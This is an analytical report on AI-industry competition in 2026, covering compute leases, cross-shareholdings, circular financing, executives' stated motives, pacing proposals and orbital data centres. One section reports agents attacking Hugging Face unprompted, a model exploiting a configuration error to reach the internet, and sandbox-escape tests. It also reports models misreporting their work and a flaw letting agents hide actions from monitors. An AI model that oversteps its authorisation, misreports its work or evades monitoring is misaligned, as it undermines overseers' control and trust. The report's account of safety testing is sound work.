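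The laboratories' own measurements suggest that AI is doing a fast-growing share of their work. Anthropic (2026) reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models made those ratings, so they need independent confirmation. OpenAI said the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But its agents still needed human help with more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully.

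Outsiders can check a little of this. The source code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, is public, and Epoch AI found that its contributors merged very-high-effort code on about 2 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8 per cent a year later. That is a large change, but it concerns building a software product, not finding better ways to train models.

More code does not necessarily bring as much more progress. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Research may have a similar bottleneck. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

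If AI research had become self-sustaining, with each model speeding up work on the next, capabilities should be improving faster each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) proposes using scores like Epoch's to look for this acceleration. Progress on the ECI sped up in 2024, but Epoch AI notes that this roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the top score rose by about 16 points a year, close to the earlier trend. Globaia has since put the record at 174. If that was the record at the end of November, the top score has risen by about 18 points a year since GPT-5. This could be the start of an acceleration, but Epoch re-estimates old scores whenever it adds data, and the uncertainty range around a new leader's score can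 be 12 points wide.

The gap between companies has also failed to widen as the theory predicts. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it was 2.9 points ahead of its nearest rival, xAI. Ten months later it was 0.3 points ahead of Anthropic, which had gained 16.7 points while OpenAI gained 11.3. If having the best model had given OpenAI a strong advantage in research, its lead should have widened. Anthropic may have gained more from using AI in its own research, but if so, that gain did not depend on starting in the lead.

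The indices cover only models that outsiders can test. A developer that uses a stronger model internally for months before releasing it could have a longer lead than the public scores suggest, and its competitors would have to guess how far ahead it was.

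## Contracts and shareholdings between the rivals

Some of the computing power built for xAI now runs competitors' models. SpaceX earns billions from compute leases, contracts under which one company pays to use another's data-centre capacity. Other competitors also rent from each other, and several own shares in their rivals. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic described Amazon, Google and Microsoft as its investors, competitors and customers all at once, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026).

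SpaceX and Anthropic both listed their shares in 2026, so the terms of the SpaceX leases appear in filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). SpaceX disclosed Google's lease on 5 June. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia processors, according to Moon (2026), in *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month*. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has owned part of SpaceX since 2015, when SpaceX was worth $12 billion, according to NewsGhana's *Google Rents AI Compute From SpaceX for US$920 Million*. Google expected its stake to be worth over $100 billion after SpaceX listed, according to Shah (2026), in *Google to pay SpaceX $920 million monthly for AI compute hardware*.

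The figures for Amazon come from company announcements. Alphabet's share of Anthropic is less certain. In March 2025 the New York Times reported, citing court documents, that Google owned 14 per cent without voting rights, but Anthropic has issued many new shares since. The table's gigawatt figures for Anthropic's deals with Amazon and Google come from inter.capital, an investment site, which is a weaker source than a filing.

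| Relationship | Date | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic rents from SpaceX | May to October 2026 | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Anthropic's prospectus, in Infobae |
| Google rents from SpaceX | June 2026 | $920 million a month, about $30 billion in all | SpaceX filing, in Moon |
| OpenAI rents from AWS | November 2025, February 2026 | $38 billion, then a further $100 billion over eight years | Company announcements |
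| Anthropic rents from AWS | April 2026 | Up to 5 GW | inter.capital |
| Anthropic uses Google's TPUs, supplied by Broadcom | April 2026 | About 3.5 GW, from 2027 | inter.capital |
| Amazon owns part of OpenAI | February 2026 | $50 billion committed | Company announcement |
| Amazon owns part of Anthropic | From 2023 | $8 billion announced by November 2024 | Company announcements |
| Alphabet owns part of Anthropic | Early 2025 | 14 per cent at the time | Court documents, in the New York Times |
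| Alphabet owns part of SpaceX | From 2015 | Over $100 billion expected after the listing | Shah |

### The lease between Anthropic and SpaceX

Anthropic announced on 6 May 2026, without giving a price, that it would use all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia processors. Two weeks later SpaceX disclosed a fee of $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in total (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). By then the deal also covered part of Colossus 2, SpaceX's newer site. The companies kept expanding the deal until October. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the terms each company filed.

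| | SpaceX's prospectus, June | Anthropic's prospectus, October |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Total | $43.75–46.25 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| Either side can first give notice | About August 2026 | January and March 2027, under separate agreements |
| Notice period | 90 days | 90 days |

The $120.5 billion is the most Anthropic would pay, and it could avoid most of that by ending the agreements early. It expects to have all the capacity, and so to pay the full fee, from December 2026. If it gave notice as soon as it could, both agreements would end by the end of June 2027, and it would owe at most about $22 billion for the months from December.

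SpaceX depends heavily on this income. One client, which SpaceX calls Customer B, supplied 19.5 per cent of its revenue in the second quarter and 34.5 per cent, or about $5 billion, in the third. Bloomberg identified Customer B as Anthropic, citing a person familiar with the matter. If that is correct, Anthropic supplied two-thirds of the revenue of SpaceX's AI business in the third quarter.

Leasing probably supplied between 35 and 46 per cent of SpaceX's revenue, although *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts it at more than half. Business Today reports that another unnamed client, Customer A, supplied 16.6 per cent of revenue in the third quarter, which would bring leasing's share to 51 per cent if Customer A were Google. But that would leave only about $0.1 billion of AI revenue from everything else, and the AI business had earned $818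 million in the first quarter, before the leases began.

Nobody outside SpaceX and Anthropic knows whether their lease will last. An unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts suggested that the contract would not continue beyond mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. A week after the summary, in November, he said Anthropic had told him that it would most likely want another 10 GW, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*. Anthropic has announced no such order.

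### Why SpaceX rents to competitors

SpaceX had spare computing power. xAI used less than half of Colossus in 2025, according to New York Times reporting summarised in IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* (2026). In May SpaceX told investors that it had "sufficient capacity" for both its own models and its obligations to Anthropic, according to IBTimes UK's *Why is Anthropic Paying Elon Musk's SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month?* Processors lose value even when idle, so SpaceX had good reason to rent out those it wasn't using.

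SpaceX also rented out newer machines. Musk had indicated that Colossus 2 would be for xAI alone, according to Shah, yet Anthropic was moving into it by late May. SpaceX was training Grok 5 there at the time, according to the filing quoted by Willison (2026).

The rent is high enough to explain much of this. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* puts the cost of the first Colossus 2 clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt and calculates that Anthropic's original fee would repay SpaceX in under a month. That cost appears to exclude the chips. At Bernstein's estimate of $35 billion per gigawatt, the 300 megawatts at Colossus 1 would cost $10.5 billion, or more than eight months of the original fee, before running costs. The payback period would be longer still because the fee also covered part of Colossus 2, but it would be short for equipment that SpaceX can use for several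 years.

Musk also seems to doubt that Grok can keep up. In August he renamed a group chat of several hundred engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete", according to a New York Times report cited in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat*. He reportedly asked engineers to justify the processors they used and cared more about revenue per processor than about benchmark scores. In November SpaceX disbanded the 60-person team behind its image and video generator, Grok Imagine.

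The leases put a rough upper limit on what SpaceX thinks additional training is worth. Google pays about $8,400 a month per processor, or $100,000 a year. If SpaceX chose freely between renting those processors to Google and using them for Grok, it must have expected Grok to gain less than $100,000 a year from each. This limit applies only to the processors SpaceX leased out, and it may value the ones it kept much more highly. It was also willing to spend $60 billion in shares on the coding company Cursor to improve its position.

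The leases are also evidence about how SpaceX sees the race. A company that expects the winner to take nearly everything would be reluctant to strengthen a leading competitor if it thought it could win, but might do so if it thought its own chances were poor. In the contest model, a company with a 5 per cent chance of a prize worth 1,000 has an expected loss of at most 50 from helping a rival, so it should accept any rent that leaves it with a profit above 50.

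Anthropic's lease of computing capacity from SpaceX may have hurt OpenAI more than xAI. After the deal, Anthropic raised the usage limits on its coding tool, Claude Code, at a time when some customers had been moving to OpenAI's Codex, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*.

SpaceX also kept a 90-day exit from the contract. Musk wrote in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. The exit let SpaceX collect rent while it learned whether Grok had become good enough to justify taking the machines back for it. This is the option value from the investment models, except that SpaceX gets paid while it waits. In October it gave up some of that flexibility in return for much higher rent.

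Google told reporters that it was renting computing capacity from SpaceX as "bridge capacity" because business customers' use of its Gemini products was growing faster than it could build. Musk says Google now wants more, but either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice from the start of 2027 (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*).

### How much a shareholding softens the race

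Cross-shareholdings could reduce spending on the race because each company would share in a rival's gains, but the effect is small at the sizes in the table. A stake of $100 billion was about 6 per cent of SpaceX at the $1.75 trillion valuation planned for its listing, so if SpaceX took a dollar of profit from Google, Alphabet would recover about six cents as a shareholder. In the contest model, if each of four companies owned 14 per cent of one rival, each would spend 179 on a prize of 1,000, less than 5 per cent below the 187.5 it would spend if none owned any shares. Shares without votes also give their owner no way to make the other company slow down.

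Amazon's cloud business is a better hedge, but it works only if Amazon has enough data centres to serve Anthropic and OpenAI. It may make Amazon less dependent on the success of its own models while still giving it a reason to build data centres.

### Circular financing

Shareholdings can also increase spending. In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, which uses the money to buy from the supplier. Amazon's $50 billion investment in OpenAI fits this pattern, because OpenAI agreed at the same time to spend another $100 billion at AWS. Amazon was to pay $15 billion upfront and the rest if OpenAI met certain conditions.

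Suppose that OpenAI spends the first $15 billion on computing from AWS.

1. Amazon pays OpenAI $15 billion for shares. This is not an expense, because Amazon has exchanged cash for another asset. It does not reduce free cash flow either, because that measure leaves out purchases of shares.
2. OpenAI pays the $15 billion to AWS as it uses the data centres. Amazon records the payments as revenue, and they count towards its free cash flow.
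3. Amazon has its $15 billion back, less the cost of providing the service, and still owns the shares. If new investors later pay a higher price for OpenAI's shares, Amazon can also report a gain.

AWS's growth then helps Amazon persuade lenders to finance more data centres, although none of the $15 billion came from an outside customer. Including the earlier contract, OpenAI has committed $138 billion to AWS, or roughly $17 billion a year over eight years. Amazon's full $50 billion would cover nearly three years of that.

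Amazon's revenue from OpenAI is still real, because OpenAI receives computing power and uses it to serve people who pay for ChatGPT. OpenAI also has money from subscriptions and other investors, so nobody can show that a particular dollar from Amazon went back to Amazon. The arrangement works if OpenAI's customers eventually pay enough to cover the cost of the machines. If they do not, Amazon could lose a large customer and much of the value of its OpenAI shares at the same time. Equipment makers such as Lucent took a similar risk during the fibre boom, when they lent telephone companies money to buy their products.

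### Who would bear the losses

This kind of support has helped Anthropic sign computing deals that would cost far more than its current sales. Its five largest would cost about $103 billion a year on average once delivered, while its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was running at about $46 billion a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. In the first half of the year, less than a third of its computing costs came from serving customers, and most of the rest went on research, training and internal use.

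Anthropic's revenue may still grow enough to cover these commitments. Its first-half revenue was 14 times that of a year earlier, and it would now need to grow about 2.2-fold just to match the cost of the five deals. Anthropic also raised $81.3 billion when it listed in November, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, but that would cover less than one year of those costs.

Suppliers and lenders carry part of the risk. A company set up to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic owes about $35 billion, and Broadcom, which helps Google make the chips, has guaranteed $29 billion of that debt, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom would have to cover most of the loss. Without the guarantee, Anthropic would probably have had to pay more for the chips or take fewer.

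SpaceX would probably suffer first if demand for Claude fell. Anthropic can cancel its SpaceX agreements fairly soon, whereas most of its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft require it to pay even for capacity it does not use. Those contracts protect the three cloud companies only as long as Anthropic can pay. In a severe slump, Google and Amazon could lose Anthropic's payments just as their shares in it fell in value.

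The shareholdings therefore protect a company if a competitor beats it, but not if the whole industry sells less than expected. In that case they spread losses to companies whose own products may be selling well. So far there is more evidence that these ties help finance construction than that they restrain it. Amazon and Alphabet, which hold some of the largest stakes in competitors, both raised their spending plans in 2026, but they may have done so because they are also large cloud providers.

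### The dispute over Cursor

A company that depends on a competitor also risks being cut off. Cursor, a popular tool that helps programmers write software, uses AI models from several developers, including OpenAI. In June 2026 SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor's parent company, Anysphere, for $60 billion in shares. SpaceX wanted a stronger competitor to tools such as Claude Code and Codex, according to Fortune (2026), and was already training a model with Cursor.

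SpaceX's purchase of Cursor closed in August. On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November. Until then, Cursor would get no new models, including Astra. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel after a change of ownership, and OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it did not trust SpaceX to respect its terms because Musk's companies had broken contracts with it before.

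OpenAI also had a commercial motive. IDC (2026), a market research firm, argued that removing OpenAI's models from Cursor, a leading competitor, would strengthen Codex. It also expected the decision to push SpaceX to combine Cursor more closely with Grok. Programmers with their own OpenAI accounts could still use its models in Cursor, so the planned cut-off was only partial.

OpenAI's plan to cut off SpaceX-owned Cursor's access to its models never took full effect. OpenAI extended access on 12 November without setting a new deadline, and on 2 December the companies announced a new agreement. Under it, Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, would get the GPT-6 models, including Astra (*OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, 2026). OpenAI said the agreement contained stronger protections on how SpaceX could use its models and their outputs. Neither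 company disclosed the price.

The new protections are consistent with OpenAI's original explanation, but also with a threat meant to get a better deal. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays TechCrunch's suggestions that OpenAI wanted more revenue before listing its shares and that SpaceX hoped to win OpenAI as a data-centre customer. Neither company has confirmed this. The dispute does show that companies may keep doing business with each other when both would lose by stopping, even if their leaders have fought in court.

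The risk of losing a supplier can still lead a company to secure its own capacity. Anthropic has started a programme called Anthropic Direct, partly to depend less on suppliers that compete with it. Other companies provide the buildings and power, and Anthropic leases the computing capacity. One five-year lease under the programme will cost $125.2 billion before interest, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*.

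## Executives' statements, court records and conduct during pauses

Analysts, reporters and politicians have asked the heads of the four companies why they spend so much on computing power. The executives mention fear of a rival, demand from customers, and a belief that AI will soon improve enough to use whatever they build. Readers can partly check these public statements against emails that came out in court and against what the companies did in the summer and autumn of 2026, when OpenAI stopped some of its work while its competitors carried on.

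### Reasons given in public

In July 2024 an analyst from Barclays asked Sundar Pichai whether the industry might have built too much by the following year. Pichai answered that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting", according to Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024). He said Google could use spare capacity elsewhere in its business, but failing to "be at the front" would hurt it far more.

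A company without rivals could make much the same argument as Pichai. For example, it might expect next year's demand to fall between 100 and 200 units of capacity, with every level equally likely. If each idle unit costs it 1 and each missing unit costs it 3 in lost profit, it should build 175 units, the point at which the last unit is three times as likely to sit idle as to be used. If the customers it turns away would switch permanently to a rival, a missing unit might cost 9, and the company should build 190. Pichai's remark is true in both cases, so we cannot use it to determine how much of Google's spending is due to rivals.

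Pichai's reassurance about spare capacity was also easier to give in 2024. Alphabet's capex that quarter was about $13 billion, one-fourth of what it spent in the third quarter of 2026, and its own cash flow covered it. Two years later he put more emphasis on customers. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, credited "strong demand for AI infrastructure and AI solutions" for Google's cloud growth.

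Andy Jassy has consistently cited customer demand to explain Amazon's spending. In February 2025 he told analysts that Amazon does not buy capacity unless it sees "significant signals of demand", and he called AI probably the biggest opportunity in business since the internet. He gave demand as the reason again that October and in the summer of 2026. Chittum reported that Amazon was still repeating its spending forecast in late October 2026, even though its free cash flow was deeply negative. This consistency lends Jassy's explanation some support, though part of the demand comes from OpenAI, which Amazon helps to finance.

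Sam Altman has given both demand and technical progress as reasons for OpenAI's spending. In 2025 he said that OpenAI had better models that it lacked the capacity to offer. He expected to spend "more aggressively than any company who's ever spent on anything ahead of progress", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Will Spend 'Trillions' On Data Centres Despite AI Bubble*. The rivals he mentioned were countries, and The Decoder reported his warning that others, probably meaning China, were investing much faster in chip manufacturing and energy.

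Altman's fullest defence of OpenAI's commitments came in a post on X on 6 November 2025. He wrote that the risk of having too little computing power was "more significant and more likely" than the risk of having too much (PC Gamer, 2025). Altman was also judging which mistake was more likely, whereas Pichai had compared only how bad each would be. He expected revenue to be running at more than $20 billion a year by the end of 2025 and at hundreds of billions by 2030, according to techpartner.news' *OpenAI does not 'want government guarantees' for massive AI data center buildout* (2025). The commitments he was defending averaged $175 billion a year, nearly nine times the 2025 figure, so his argument depended almost entirely on future growth.

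Altman was also trying to end an embarrassment. A day earlier, another OpenAI executive had suggested that the government might help finance AI infrastructure, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). Altman's post denied that OpenAI wanted guarantees for its data centres. Senator Elizabeth Warren was not convinced, and wrote to OpenAI that she feared it was preparing to seek them, citing a letter it had sent to the White House in October. Because Altman wrote the post during this dispute, it is good evidence of how OpenAI wanted to justify its spending, but much weaker evidence of why it had signed the contracts months earlier.

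OpenAI made a different argument to investors in 2026, telling them that it had far more computing power than Anthropic, according to Kim in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. This is a sales pitch too, but it suggests that OpenAI thinks a lead in compute helps it raise money, whether or not the lead produces better models.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took the opposite view. He said in December 2025 that some companies were "YOLO-ing", slang for taking reckless risks, and in February 2026 that Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some others. Kim thought Anthropic would suffer for having underestimated demand. Within months it was renting a data centre from SpaceX. So far, Anthropic's experience supports what Pichai and Altman said about the risk of building too little.

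Elon Musk has been the most candid about rivals. In January 2024 he said staying competitive in AI cost at least several billion dollars a year. That July he wrote that xAI would build its Memphis cluster itself because "our fundamental competitiveness depends on being faster than any other AI company," adding that this was the only way to catch up. By late 2026 he was talking about how much capacity Anthropic and Google wanted to rent from him.

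| | Fear of a rival | Customer demand | Expected technical progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pichai (Google) | July 2024, by implication | July 2026 | July 2024 |
| Jassy (Amazon) | – | February 2025 to summer 2026 | February 2025 |
| Altman (OpenAI) | 2025, but about other countries | 2025 | 2025 |
| Musk (xAI) | January and July 2024 | Autumn 2026 | – |

Pichai and Musk both talked more about customers once they had more computing power to sell. Their motives may have changed, or they may have gained a better reason to give in public.

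### Emails about Google's lead

Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and sued it in 2024, claiming that it had abandoned its purpose as a non-profit. Both sides then released emails from the early years, many of them about Google.

In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". That November Musk wanted OpenAI to announce $1 billion of funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. In early 2016 he urged OpenAI to pay whatever it took to hire the best researchers, or Google's DeepMind would beat it. By January 2018 he thought OpenAI was certain to fail against Google, and he backed a plan to attach it to Tesla, his car company, which could fund it. In December 2018, after leaving OpenAI's board, he wrote: "This needs billions per year immediately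 or forget it."

OpenAI had almost nothing to sell in those years, so customer demand cannot explain the sums. Musk based his estimate of how much OpenAI needed on how much Google had. The capex revisions of 2026 could not reveal this kind of matching.

The fear was partly commercial and partly about who would control AGI. In September 2017 Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two other OpenAI founders, told Musk that they shared his worry that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". They also worried that Musk wanted that much control for himself. Someone who wants to keep a rival from controlling AGI might accept lower returns than any ordinary investor would, and the investment models leave this motive out.

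These emails deserve different weight from a remark on an earnings call. The people who wrote them had no shareholders to reassure and were writing years before the lawsuit that made the emails public. But people also write to colleagues to persuade them. Musk wanted OpenAI to join Tesla, and his case was stronger the further ahead Google looked.

The parties also chose which emails to exhibit. Musk's lawyers used Altman's early messages about a non-profit alternative to Google. OpenAI published Musk's demands for billions to show that he knew donations would not be enough. Google's lead appears in both selections, so neither side invented the fear of it, though it helped both sides' cases. The emails stop in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. They are good evidence of why OpenAI first needed so much money, but not of why it signed its 2025 contracts, and they contain nothing about how Google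 or Amazon sets a budget.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, expressed the same fear in an email that became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google. In June 2019 he told Satya Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" when he studied Google's lead in training AI models. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI the following month.

### What OpenAI stopped

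In July 2026, during a security test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. It wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's set-up, which let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these problems and cut off internet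 access. It resumed reinforcement learning and the internal use of its best models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In late September it said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, according to Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

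In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". They gave no figure. The best models have been gaining about 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so by a rough estimate, losing all progress for 11 days would have set OpenAI back about 0.45 points. That is slightly more than its lead over Anthropic in June, but too small for the index to measure reliably. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra may have set OpenAI back further. Its replacement came out about seven weeks later, which is also the median time a model has recently spent in first place.

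The pauses show that OpenAI was willing to fall somewhat behind its competitors, since a company that thought any delay would ruin it would have kept training and released the model. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to stop. It has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and another break-in could have brought lawsuits and driven away customers. In Tan's model, a loss that falls only on the company responsible gives it a reason to wait even during a race. The pauses are as consistent with this commercial motive as with concern for the public.

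OpenAI's competitors kept going while its training was paused. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, initially with restricted access, on 30 September, before the pause had ended, and neither Amazon nor xAI announced a comparable halt. This is only a weak test of whether they race because OpenAI does, since they had little time to respond and good reason to expect OpenAI to resume. They also could not tell from public statements when the pause had ended, because OpenAI disclosed only on 23 October that it had been training again for three weeks.

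### Amodei's proposal and the replies

Shortly before the September pause, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to slow down. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack showed what a swarm of badly behaved agents could do. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

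Amodei proposed that each company first give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that the evaluators can check how models are trained as well as the finished products. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Governments would help, because some forms of coordination raise legal problems. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else.

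He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, not to stop training models. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers by studying them. Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 5.5 later that September was compatible with the proposal, but it shows how much the proposal allows.

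Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. He said pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported that he accepted the shift to safety would have a downside but thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence in American AI companies. Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

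Musk wrote "Dario is right" but added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If so, companies would keep competing inside their laboratories, where rivals could no longer see their progress. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that such hidden progress makes a joint slowdown harder to sustain.

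Sceptics suspected other motives. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and Alberto notes that some readers dismissed the essay as marketing. Fudenberg and Koh record that others warned government intervention would mainly protect the leading companies. A slowdown that kept every company in the same order would suit one near the top. A slowdown of only the leaders could suit a company that was behind, so xAI's support is no easier to interpret than Anthropic's. A promise to let outsiders in is better evidence of sincerity than agreement on X, because it requires the company to give something up and others can check whether the company keeps it.

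President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China. But later in September the White House agreed a voluntary accord with AI companies that recommended measures similar to Amodei's first step.

### Attempts to agree on a limit

In October Altman took OpenAI's staff through three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*. The Information doubted that all the leading developers would agree on one. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers compare their models' perplexity to measure how far each had got. He published OpenAI's own figures even though they would help competitors see where it stood.

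Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss from the scaling curve. If L is a model's average loss on unseen text, its perplexity is e^L. A perplexity of 8 means the model's predictions of the next fragment of text are as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely fragments. Altman and Brockman proposed shared thresholds based on perplexity and other tests. Before going past a threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards, starting with the ability to monitor its models.

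Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the figures but objected that developers divide text into fragments in different ways, which changes the score, and that perplexity measures only the first stage of training. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier, because most of the improvement between them came from later training and from reasoning. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of that progress.

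OpenAI wants common rules because it does not know whether other developers follow comparable standards, and it does not want the more careful ones to fall behind. Here it admits that rivals affect its decisions more plainly than Altman did in anything he wrote about data centres. But competition also makes the rules harder to enforce. According to Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic and OpenAI have given evaluators access, but not to everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets.

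Even with limited access, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they reported in October. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards on its products, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times.

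Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, then proposed laws that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself. He still thought a complete pause was neither feasible nor desirable. He also acknowledged a difficulty in Anthropic's strategy, which is that a leading company has more influence over how others behave but speeds up the whole field by staying ahead.

### Slower training without slower construction

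None of this visibly reduced data-centre construction. At the end of October, Alphabet and Amazon kept their capital spending forecasts for the year, and SpaceX planned to spend more in the fourth quarter than in the third. OpenAI continued to raise money.

A company can slow training and keep building data centres without contradicting itself. A data centre takes years to plan and build, so an 11-day pause, or even a seven-week delay to a model, gives a company little reason to cancel one. It can use the chips to serve customers while training is paused. Safety work also needs computing power, as OpenAI's teams of escaping agents did. Even a strict limit on perplexity would leave developers free to spend more on reinforcement learning and on giving finished models more computing time per answer.

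A company might even build more because it expects a slowdown. If the rules held every developer's models to a similar level, customers would have less reason to choose by quality and more reason to choose by price and available capacity. But a limit that lasted for years would make being first less valuable, which would weaken one reason for building so much. The pauses of 2026 were too short to show which effect would be stronger. Anthropic, at least, kept expanding its lease from SpaceX until October, the month after Amodei called for a slower pace.

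## Engineering and cost studies of data centres in orbit

Difficulty getting electricity and permits holds up many new data centres. The research firm Sightline Climate estimates that 30 to 50 per cent of the capacity due to open worldwide in 2026 could be late (*Crunching the numbers*, The Economist, 2026). A data centre in orbit needs no grid connection or local planning permission, but it has to generate its own power and get rid of its heat, and no technician can visit it when a chip fails. Leaving out the chips, estimates of what an orbital data centre would cost range from about 70 per cent to more than 300 per cent of the cost of one on the ground.

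### Sunlight, chips and lasers

Most designs use a dawn-dusk orbit, which follows the line between day and night on the Earth's surface. The plane of this orbit turns once a year, so the solar panels can always face the Sun. At an altitude of 600 km, a satellite in this orbit would be in sunlight almost all the time. In an ordinary orbit at 550 km, it can spend 36 minutes of each 95-minute revolution in the Earth's shadow, according to *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026). It would then need batteries for the time in shadow and more solar panels to recharge them.

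A solar panel in constant sunlight above the atmosphere also produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Google's Project Suncatcher, gives a figure of up to eight times the output of a panel at middle latitudes.

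A rack of current AI chips draws about 120 kilowatts (kW), so a satellite of about 100 kW would be roughly equivalent to one rack. Van Berkel (2026), in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, assumes that panels in orbit yield 400 watts per square metre, so each satellite would need 250 square metres of panels. Turyshev, of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also allows for ageing panels, electrical losses and the satellite's own power use, and estimates 564 square metres, or about two tennis courts.

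The satellites would use ordinary chips. Van Berkel rules out radiation-hardened processors because they are expensive and several generations behind. Lasers would carry data between the satellites, and a few gateway satellites would exchange it with the ground.

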